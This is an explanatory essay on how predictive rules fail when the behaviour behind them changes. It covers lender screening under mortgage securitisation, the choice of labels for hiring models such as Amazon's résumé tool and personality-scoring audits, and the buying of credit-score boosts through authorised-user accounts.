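When the lender sells only a share α of its loans, whether it checks applicants depends on α. If investors trust it to check, skipping the checks earns $1,200 + $8,050 × α. This is less than the $5,400 it earns by checking as long as α is below about 52%, so the lender checks. If investors assume that it doesn't check, checking earns $5,400 − $6,440 × α. This is less than the $1,200 it earns by not checking once α is above about 65%, so the lender doesn't check. Between those thresholds, it checks only some applicants. Rajan and colleagues prove that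 their fuller model also has a lower and an upper threshold of this kind, but they don't estimate their values.

In this model, investors know that lenders have stopped checking and pay less for the loans. But anyone who predicts defaults from records made when lenders still checked will get them wrong. Rajan and colleagues present this as a case of Lucas's critique, with lenders as the people whose behaviour changes.

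### Interest rates lost the loan officer's judgement

No database records soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked for traces of it in interest rates. When lenders use what they learn in interviews, two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio often pay different rates. If lenders stop using it, the score and the ratio should explain more of the variation in rates. They explained 3% of the variation in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2006.

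Default predictions got worse, which is evidence against another possible explanation for this, that credit scores improved and lenders sensibly relied on them more. Better scores should have made the predictions more accurate.

Interest rates for borrowers with the same score moved closer together, which is evidence against another possible explanation, cheaper funding. If lenders had knowingly accepted riskier people because they could raise money cheaply by selling loans, they would have charged those people more, and rates at the same score would have spread out. The standard deviation of rates instead fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores from 500 to 599, and by about 0.05 for scores of 600 and above. The model predicts this difference, because lenders have most to learn from an interview when the score is low.

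The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), reports the same shift towards variables investors could see. It adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. That makes sense if the rate had once reflected a loan officer's opinion of the borrower and later reflected mostly the score.

### A default model from the years of checking

For the main test in the working paper, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. The model predicts default within 24 months from features that include the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan. They then applied the model, unchanged, to loans from 2001 to 2006. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error.

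| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Later borrowers looked safer by their credit scores, which rose from an average of 611 in 2001 to 636 in 2006. The model predicted fewer defaults for 2006 than for 2001, but there were twice as many.

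The errors were largest for loans where an interview would have helped most. Among 2006 loans, the error was about 8 points larger when the credit score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher.

Documentation also mattered. Low-documentation borrowers gave no proof of income and sometimes none of assets, while other borrowers proved both. Rajan and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group and refitted it each year on all earlier loans. The two models' errors were about equal for 2001 and 2002, but by 2006 the error was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 for the rest. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same places, so a local slump should have hit both.

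As a placebo test, they checked whether the same failure occurred in years when lenders' incentives had hardly changed. A model fitted on low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 underpredicted the default rate on 1999 loans by 0.9 percentage points, when the actual rate was 11.0%. When they added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000, the error was 1.0 point. The comparable error for 2001 was 3.4 points. So default models of this type didn't simply become inaccurate after a year. But there was also a recession in 2001, and the test can't separate its effect from that of securitisation.

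Falling interest rates may also explain part of the early error. The model predicts more defaults at higher interest rates, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. But American mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points for all borrowers between 2000 and 2003. The model's coefficient for fully documented loans implies that a two-point fall cuts the odds of default by more than a third. Lower rates make loans easier to repay, but they probably don't reduce defaults that much. The documentation gap is better evidence, because both groups benefited from falling rates and the predictions for low-documentation loans depended less on rates.

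The rating agencies relied on similar models. An AAA bond has a cushion of other investors who take the first losses, and the cushion should be larger when the loans behind the bond are riskier. Rajan and colleagues found almost no relation between the size of the cushion and how badly their own model underpredicted defaults in the same pool. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60% in November 2007, after lenders had already made the loans.

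### Falling house prices

One objection is that defaults would have jumped when house prices fell, however carefully lenders had checked. While prices are rising, a borrower who runs out of money can usually sell the house and pay off the loan. Once the house is worth less than the loan, selling it no longer raises enough to do that.

Rajan and colleagues agree that falling prices did some of the damage, but they note that the national house price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Prices therefore generally rose for two years after loans from 2004 or before were made, yet the model still underpredicted defaults on those loans. Some of these borrowers may have been unable to avoid default by selling, because more than 70% of the loans carried a penalty for early repayment and some owners may have borrowed again against the higher value of the house.

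For the later loans, the researchers added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan was made. No forecaster could have known this at the time, so the test gives the house-price explanation an advantage. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Default model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
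| Refitted, with house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Accounting for house prices leaves 59% of the refitted model's error for 2005 and 40% for 2006, which the working paper rounds to "approximately 50%". Only a third of the original error remains for 2005 and a quarter for 2006, but this comparison is a little unfair, because refitting on loans from 2001 onwards also fits the model to borrowers whom nobody checked, which removes part of the effect in dispute.

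None of these percentages measures how much of the crisis was due to missing checks. The refitted model's estimate of how defaults respond to house prices comes from loans made mostly while prices were rising. If defaults climb much faster once owners owe more than the house is worth, the model would understate the effect of falling prices and leave too large an error unexplained. Weak checks and falling prices can also make each other worse, which Rajan and colleagues say they did not model. The errors on loans from 2004 and earlier are smaller but harder to explain by house prices.

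Applicants might also have gamed their scores. If borrowers had pushed their scores up temporarily to get a loan, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards. Rajan and colleagues looked for such drops in another set of subprime loans and found that they were more common among people with high scores, and no more common among low-documentation borrowers. Gaming could explain where the default model failed only if it were more common among people with low scores and among low-documentation borrowers.

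### The dispute over a score of 620

Securitisation, house prices and the number of new loans all rose in the same years, so timing alone can't prove that selling loans made lenders careless. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2008) looked for a sharper comparison in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* Seru and Vig also worked on the default study.

In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, advised caution about borrowers with credit scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors in subprime loans adopted the same rule of thumb. A lender could then sell a loan to somebody with a score of 621 more easily than a loan to somebody with 619, although the two borrowers were nearly identical. If easy sales make lenders careless, borrowers just above 620 should default more often than those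 just below.

The study used more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. The number of low-documentation loans roughly doubled at a score of 620. Loans just above 620 were 10–25% more likely to default than those just below it, a difference of 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average default rate of about 5%. Interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and neighbourhood incomes showed no break at 620. The number of fully documented loans jumped at 600 instead, and default rates just above and below that score did not differ significantly. That fits the theory, because a lender has less to learn from an interview when the borrower has already proved their income.

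Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, object that the original advice about 620 was meant for lenders. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders to give applicants above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one, though it would still buy loans below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that lenders also used for loans they kept or sold to private investors. Lenders therefore had a reason to check applicants below 620 more carefully even if they never sold a loan.

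A cutoff like this can be sensible when each check has a fixed cost. If a default costs $100 and a $2 check catches half of the people who would default, checking pays only for applicants whose risk of default is above 4%. A lender would check everyone below the score that corresponds to that risk and nobody above it, so defaults would jump just above that score.

Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders had kept, which Keys and colleagues lacked for their main test. When the number of sold loans doubles at 620, lenders may be selling a larger share of their loans or just making more loans. Only a larger share would weaken their incentive to check. The table shows the changes at 620, with changes in the number of loans converted from logarithms.

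| Loans | Number of loans | Default rate (points) | Share sold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Fannie and Freddie's size limits, 2003–2007 | +36% | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Above those limits, 2003–2007 | +84% | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Low documentation, 2003–2007 | +54% | +7.9 | −0.9 |
| All loans, January 2008 to June 2009 | +45% | +0.7 | +0.2 |

The number of loans and the default rate jump in every row, but the share sold hardly changes. The last row is especially hard to reconcile with the investor explanation, because lenders still treated 620 as a dividing line after private investors had almost stopped buying. New private mortgage bonds fell from $1,146 billion in 2006 to $58 billion in 2008.

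Bubb and Kaufman then repeated the original method using only loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans also rose at a score of 620, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By Keys and colleagues' reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

Keys and colleagues had used a natural experiment to try to rule out the possibility that the cutoff at 620 was the lenders' own rule. Georgia and New Jersey briefly had strict laws against predatory lending, which made investors wary of loans from those states. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the laws were in force, and Keys and colleagues concluded that the cutoff depended on investors. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults in other ways. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the share of loans sold did not fall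 in either state compared with its neighbours.

According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues replied that the new data wrongly mixed two markets. They argued that private investors used the 620 rule only for low-documentation loans, and that including loans bound for Fannie and Freddie hid the effect. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans within the size limits had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then used data on both sold and bank-held loans and again found an effect for low-documentation subprime loans, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) still maintained that researchers can't use the cutoffs to measure how securitisation affected lenders' checks.

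Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the cutoff. Even if subprime lenders did sell a larger share of low-documentation loans above 620, Freddie Mac had separately asked lenders to check less carefully there, so comparing loans on either side of the cutoff can't separate the two causes. Bubb and Kaufman themselves call securitisation's effect on lending standards an open question. But the case made by Rajan and colleagues has to rest on the narrowing of interest rates and the pattern of errors across borrowers, which are good evidence that lenders used less soft information but weaker evidence about why they did.

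Both sides agree that lenders checked less above 620 and that borrowers just above that score defaulted more than those just below it. Among all applicants, people with a score of 620 should be very slightly safer than people with 619, but among those who got loans, they were riskier. The score therefore ranked borrowers in the wrong order at the cutoff lenders used to decide how carefully to check applicants. This is a Goodhart effect whether investors or Freddie Mac set the cutoff, and it could arise without any applicant gaming the score.

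Congress acted on the theory that selling loans was to blame. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms that securitise mortgages, or the original lenders, to keep a 5% interest in those mortgages. In the invented example above, a lender that kept 5% of its loans would still not check any borrowers. It would have to keep about 48% before investors could trust it to check every borrower.

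## Hiring classifiers trained on stand-ins for performance, 2014 to 2022

Mortgage lenders had a label close to their target, because a borrower either defaulted within two years or didn't. Employers have no such direct record of how well someone did the job, so a developer training a hiring model has to pick from the outcomes that the personnel department happens to record.

### What each label leaves out

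Performance ratings are the closest stand-in for actual performance, but few applicants get one. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a Fortune 500 company that recruits consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in 2016 and 2017, the company had ratings for 296. A rating also records a manager's opinion, which can be as biased as a recruiter's.

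Length of stay is easier to measure than performance, since an employer knows when each worker started and left, but it leaves out how well they worked. Whether an applicant was hired is even easier to record, but it gives no information about what happened after the first day.

Developers who choose "was hired" as the label must decide how to treat applicants who weren't interviewed. Li and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. Some vendors train the model to predict whether a recruiter offered an interview, while others train it to predict hiring and count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Li and colleagues used only the applicants who had an interview.

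Counting hires per interview instead of per applicant can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply from universities the recruiters know and 1,000 from universities they don't. The recruiters interview 200 from the first group and hire 20. They interview 20 from the second group and hire 3. The first group has the higher hiring rate per applicant (2% versus 0.3%), but the second has the higher rate per interview (15% versus 10%).

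| Version of the label | Familiar universities | Unfamiliar universities |
|---|---|---|
| Got an interview | 20% | 2% |
| Was hired, counting people without an interview as failures | 2% | 0.3% |
| Was hired, among people with an interview | 10% | 15% |

The first two versions mostly measure how often recruiters gave each group a chance. The third has the problem of selective labels, because those 20 may have been the best of their thousand, just as the lender's 100 accepted bankrupts were.

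Vendors still use employers' decisions as labels. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the company's matching model with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. A candidate counted as successful after getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Eightfold's model ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, against 77% for the best language model. Eightfold's model, which the company had trained on hiring data, was better at predicting employers' decisions, but the test can't show which model would have found better workers.

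### Construct validity

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe, and they have developed methods for checking the results. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these methods to computer science. They call the unobservable thing a construct and its measurable stand-in an operationalisation. In hiring, the construct is the target and the operationalisation is the label. Construct validity is the degree to which measurements of the stand-in are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct.

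Computer scientists mostly test whether a model predicts the label in new cases, and a model can pass that test even if the label is a poor measure of what it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach cite American health programmes that chose patients for extra care by predicting who would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

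A measurement should also be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model based on pupils' test scores rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

They divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies these aspects to a call centre that trains a model on the label "stayed a year".

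| Aspect | What it asks | "Stayed a year" |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes. Someone who leaves after a month has hardly repaid their training. |
| Content | Does the label cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. It ignores the quality of the work. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | The employer can compare it with trusted performance ratings. |
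| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Probably. People with few other job options stay longer. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that are not part of it? | The employer can check customer complaints and promotions. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers expect of the construct? | People with more relevant skills should stay longer. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Recruiters may start to prefer applicants with nowhere else to go. |

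Content validity also covers how the label is defined. The label "stayed a year" puts someone who left on day 360 in the same class as someone who left on day 10, and it does not distinguish dismissals from resignations.

The most awkward problem for a developer is poor discriminant validity, meaning that retention also reflects things other than performance. A good worker may leave for a better offer, while a mediocre one stays because no offer comes. A model trained to predict retention can learn signs of having few alternatives, such as living in a town with one large employer, and still test well.

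An employer can check the first six aspects on old records. The consequences of using a label, the aspect that Goodhart's law concerns, appear only once people act on it, so a label can pass every check on past data and still fail in use. Jacobs and Wallach describe school districts that used pupils' test scores to decide which teachers to keep. Teachers then taught to the test, and schools manipulated the scores.

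### Amazon's résumé model

The best-known hiring model is one Amazon never fully adopted. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous people familiar with the work.

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to automate the search for good candidates. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

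By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but the developers couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

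According to Dastin's sources, the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon shut it down when it was returning results almost at random. Later accounts often leave this out. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives only the risk of further discrimination as the reason for the shutdown. Accounts also differ on how far Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

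People also tend to make assumptions about the training label. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, links the bias to the make-up of Amazon's existing workforce. That is plausible, but Dastin doesn't report which outcome the models were trained to predict, or whether they predicted an outcome at all.

The missing detail matters because a mostly male pool isn't enough to produce the bias. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. The word "women's" wouldn't change an applicant's odds of being hired, so a model trained to predict hiring would learn nothing from it. Either women had done worse on whatever label Amazon used, or the tool scored résumés by their resemblance to past ones, which would penalise any unusual word. In the first case the label needs replacing, while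 in the second the tool had no label and used past résumés instead.

### Personality scores that depend on the file

Some vendors score applicants' personalities instead of predicting their job performance. Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested two such tools, Crystal and Humantic AI, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality* (2022). Both tools use a résumé or LinkedIn profile to score applicants on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls "calculativeness"). These are the four traits of DiSC, a commercial personality test whose website advises against using it to screen applicants. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied far more than the DiSC traits.

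The researchers tested only whether a person's scores stayed the same when something irrelevant changed, not whether the scores were right or whether personality predicts performance. They collected résumés and LinkedIn profiles from 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, submitted them in different forms, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores for each trait. A common textbook standard for decisions about individuals is a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. The table gives the range of correlations, from the least stable trait to the most stable.

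| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé, a month later | no change | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's steadiness score rose from about 30 to about 60 for two people when the researchers submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and it halved for two others. Humantic AI did better on file format, but its test, which compared PDF with Word files, was easier.

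Humantic AI's trouble with links arose because, when a résumé contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, the tool took its information from LinkedIn and permanently tied the two addresses together. When the researchers then submitted a page containing only the email address, they got back the same personality. They also changed the tool's score for the LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked résumé that contained words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial".

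Some rows are weaker evidence than others. The students had probably updated their LinkedIn profiles over 7 to 10 months, although a new job shouldn't change anyone's personality much. Humantic AI scored the résumés with and without links about four months apart. Its figures for résumés against LinkedIn profiles come from only the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. Crystal's figures for this comparison are stronger evidence because it scored both documents on the same day.

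Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. However, instability only limits how valid a score can be and doesn't show how valid it is. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If 0.23 is the reliability of Crystal's dominance score, its correlation with job performance could be as high as 0.48, which is above every figure in Sackett and colleagues' revised table. This upper limit isn't evidence that the score works, and the vendors claimed accuracy of 80% or more without explaining how they had measured it. Both tools also let employers rank people scored from résumés against people scored from LinkedIn, so an applicant's rank could depend on which document the employer had.

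Interview software has had less outside testing of this kind. Dastin reported that in 2018 HireVue was analysing candidates' speech and facial expressions in video interviews. The clearest published failure is in an automated phone interview that scored "English competency". When the journalist Hilke Schellmann, one of Rhea's co-authors, tried it, it gave scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because the score must have reflected something other than English. The result doesn't show how well the software ranks people who do speak English, and it can't be applied to video scoring, which uses different features.

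### A job test that worked, and managers who overruled it

The best evidence in favour of hiring algorithms comes from a simpler product, an online job test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied its use at 15 firms that employ people in the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions on technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations that come up in the job. The test's vendor had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance and used the results to rate new applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

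The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. That label has the gaps described above, but it suits this job unusually well. Half the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed no more than 99 days. The firms paid for several weeks of training first, so even a talented worker who left after a month was a loss.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while controlling for location, hiring date and local unemployment. Their data covered nearly 266,000 hires. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The share who lasted six months rose by 6 percentage points and the share who lasted a year by 7.5. These firms had chosen to buy the test, so other firms might gain less.

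In the second half of the study, Hoffman and colleagues examined whether managers improved on the test by overruling it. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired a yellow but not a green, or a red but not a yellow or green. The exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring that yellow ahead of the seven remaining greens counts as seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have counted as 40, so the manager's exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

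Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who overruled the test at a rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose time in the job was about 6% shorter. If managers had overruled the test because they noticed something it missed, those who did so more often should have hired better people.

Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, which weakens this result. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. They therefore repeated the analysis on pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than that red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow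 stayed 4% longer than that yellow, but this estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

The researchers also tested whether managers were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, at six firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and precise enough to rule out a gain in output per hour of more than 1.7% of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate.

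In the same data, the test clearly increased how long people stayed, but it may not have made them work faster. Its estimated effect on output per hour was about 7% of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. In a job where turnover is the main expense, the longer stays are enough to make the test worth buying. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers may have more useful information about applicants when the job is skilled or when they will supervise the people they hire.

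Li and colleagues cite Bo Cowgill's 2020 study of résumé screening as further evidence that algorithms can improve hiring quality for skilled work. Their own study tests this on recruiters whose task resembles the one Amazon wanted to automate.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The Fortune 500 company in *Hiring as Exploration* rejects 95% of applicants based on an online form, and one interview in ten leads to a hire. Li and colleagues built two models to choose whom to interview. Both started with the same records of people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, labeled by whether each person was hired.

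The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Like a lender that is too pessimistic about a group, it may never discover its mistake. The second model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is large when an applicant's features are rare in the training data. The method ranks applicants by an upper confidence bound, which is the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow.

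In the earlier example, suppose the recruiters had hired only one of the 20 interviewees from unfamiliar universities. The standard model would predict 5% for that group and 10% for the familiar one, and would interview only the familiar one. If the type of university is the model's only feature, Li and colleagues' formula for B reduces to

B = √((1 − s) / n),

where n is the number of past interviewees in the applicant's group and s is that group's share of all past interviewees. For the unfamiliar group, n is 20, s is 9% and B is 0.21, which gives a score of 0.05 + 0.42 = 0.47. For the familiar group B is 0.02 and the score is 0.14. The second model therefore interviews people from unfamiliar universities. If they keep succeeding at a rate of only 5%, the bonus shrinks, and after a little over 100 interviews the familiar group scores higher again. If they do better than that, the model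 has found good candidates whom the standard model would have missed.

Li and colleagues ran both models on the applicants from January 2018 to April 2019 and set each to select as many people for interview as the recruiters did. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' selections, 4.2% of the standard model's and 24.3% of the exploring model's.

### Judging applicants nobody interviewed

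To find out whether the models chose better candidates, Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants who were never interviewed would have done in interviews, and they tried three methods.

The researchers first modelled recruiters' preferences and compared this model with the standard and exploring models on applicants who had been interviewed, since their outcomes are known. Applicants ranked in the top half by the recruiter model but not by the standard model were hired 7.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the reverse. In the same comparison with the exploring model, the figures were 6.3% and 16.6%. These comparisons could be unfair to recruiters, whose main contribution may be to screen out hopeless applicants before the interview.

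The second method uses reweighting to cover all applicants, as lenders do for reject inference. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the standard model's choices and 27% of the exploring model's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' actual choices.

Unrecorded information, which reweighting can't correct for, is less of a worry here than with the loan officer who phoned employers. These recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters, although they did see the names of universities, which the researchers had reduced to categories. The company also assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some much stricter than others, which allows the same check as with the two loan officers. The strict recruiters' choices did no better in interviews than the lenient recruiters' choices, so there was no sign of useful hunches.

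The third method uses the same differences between recruiters to study applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are in the right direction, but they are no larger than chance would produce and far smaller than the threefold improvement that reweighting suggests. The two methods cover different applicants, so both results can be true. But the reweighting estimate depends on a stronger assumption, and the third method, which relies on that assumption least, gives the weakest support for an improvement.

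The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was modestly lower than the standard model's over the whole period, though the two were the same by the end. Neither model visibly learned anything in those 16 months, so the long-run case for exploring rests on simulations. In one, Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until every one of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model detected this severe conditional shift quickly. The standard model detected it much later because it had been interviewing so few Black applicants. When the researchers made a minority group weaker instead, the exploring model drastically cut the number it selected.

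Both models used race, ethnicity and gender as features, which could be illegal. Removing those features cut the exploring model's share of Black and Hispanic applicants from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and slightly lowered its estimated hiring rate. Forcing the standard model to match the make-up of the applicant pool did much worse, lowering its hiring rate to about 10%.

All these gains are measured in hires. A model that predicts who will be hired saves interviewers' time, but the interviewers still decide who counts as a success. An applicant must also accept the offer to count as hired, so a strong applicant who declines counts as a failure. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained both models to predict offers instead.

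Li and colleagues had mid-year ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Scores from the two hiring models had no significant relation to top ratings, while the recruiters' preferences had a negative one. Recruiters may be poor judges of applicants, but selection could produce the same result, because someone who looked weak on paper and was hired anyway must have done very well in the interviews. The exploring model's scores did predict promotion among 233 workers. They treat this evidence as suggestive, and it is too limited to show whether the people their models preferred would have been better at the job.

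### Short-run default and long-run profit

A convenient label can mislead people as well as models. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie and colleagues studied a lender that wanted long-run profit but judged its loan staff on short-run default. The staff made choices that favored low short-run default at the expense of long-run profit.

Choosing the applicant least likely to default on a first loan can reduce a lender's profit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender earns £30 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £200 on each default. One applicant has a 5% risk of default and will never borrow again, so the lender can expect to make 0.95 × £30 − 0.05 × £200 = £18.50. Another has a 10% risk, but after repaying will take out and repay three more loans. The lender can expect to make £7 on the first loan and 0.9 × £90 = £81 on the others, or £88 in all. An employee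 whose bonus depends on the default rate of first loans will choose the less profitable applicant, and so will a model trained to predict first-loan defaults, even though it predicts both risks correctly.

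## Theories of applicants who respond to the rule, 2007 to 2026

Lenders, employers and developers caused most of the trouble in the failures described so far, and applicants barely changed their behavior. Around 2007, some American borrowers began to raise their credit scores by paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account. Computer scientists have since built a theory of what a lender should do when applicants respond to its rule.

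### Renting a stranger's credit history

An authorised user may spend on somebody else's credit card without being liable for the bill. Spouses add each other to their cards, and parents add their children. The account's whole history then appears on the authorised user's credit report, so someone newly added can show twenty years of punctual payments.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner explain in *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010) why credit scores counted authorised-user accounts. Many married women had struggled to get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, American rules have therefore required lenders to consider a spouse's accounts if the applicant is allowed to use them. But banks reported all authorised users to the credit bureaus without noting which were spouses, so scoring companies couldn't tell them apart and counted everyone.

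Companies began selling authorized-user places on other people's credit cards in 2007. According to American Banker's *Crackdown on Piggybacking Creates Unintentional Woes*, a buyer could pay up to $5,000, while the cardholder typically earned $100 to $200. Buyers didn't get the card or its number, so they couldn't charge anything to it.

Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve simulated what a buyer could gain. They added an account opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit and no late payments, to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. They then recalculated the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, using a model they had built to resemble commercial ones. The average gain was 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to the next category, but only 7.9% of those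 with two or more recent late payments did.

A bought account therefore helps people with little credit history much more than people with a bad one. Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, reports that low scores rarely rose into the 700s quickly in FICO's simulations. FICO benefits if its score looks hard to manipulate, but the Federal Reserve figures also suggest this.

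In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts, and said it would still predict better than the old score. When Avery and colleagues refitted their own model without these accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with short histories or few accounts.

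The law was a bigger obstacle to excluding authorized-user accounts from credit scores than accuracy was. American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* (2008) reports that some lenders said they had to count these accounts to comply with the rules on spouses. About 35% of credit files contained at least one. Fair Isaac put the accounts back into its score, with an adjustment meant to filter out those that had been bought. It kept the method secret, so outsiders couldn't check how well it worked.

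The trade in places on strangers' accounts continued. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020) reports that the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against BoostMyScore in March 2020. The FTC alleged that the company had charged between $325 and $4,000 for such places. The settlement was for $6.6 million, but the defendants could afford to pay only $64,863.

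### Scoring as a game with two moves

Buying a place on an old account is gaming, since the buyer is no likelier to repay. Hardt and colleagues ask how accurate a lender can be if it expects this. In their model, the lender moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible set of features. An applicant with features x then sees the rule and can change x to y at a cost of c(x, y). The applicant chooses the y that maximises

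f(y) − c(x, y).

An applicant gains 2 units of utility when the decision changes from rejection (−1) to approval (+1). An applicant whom the rule would reject therefore finds the change that wins approval with the smallest loss of utility, and makes it if that loss is less than 2. Everyone else changes nothing.

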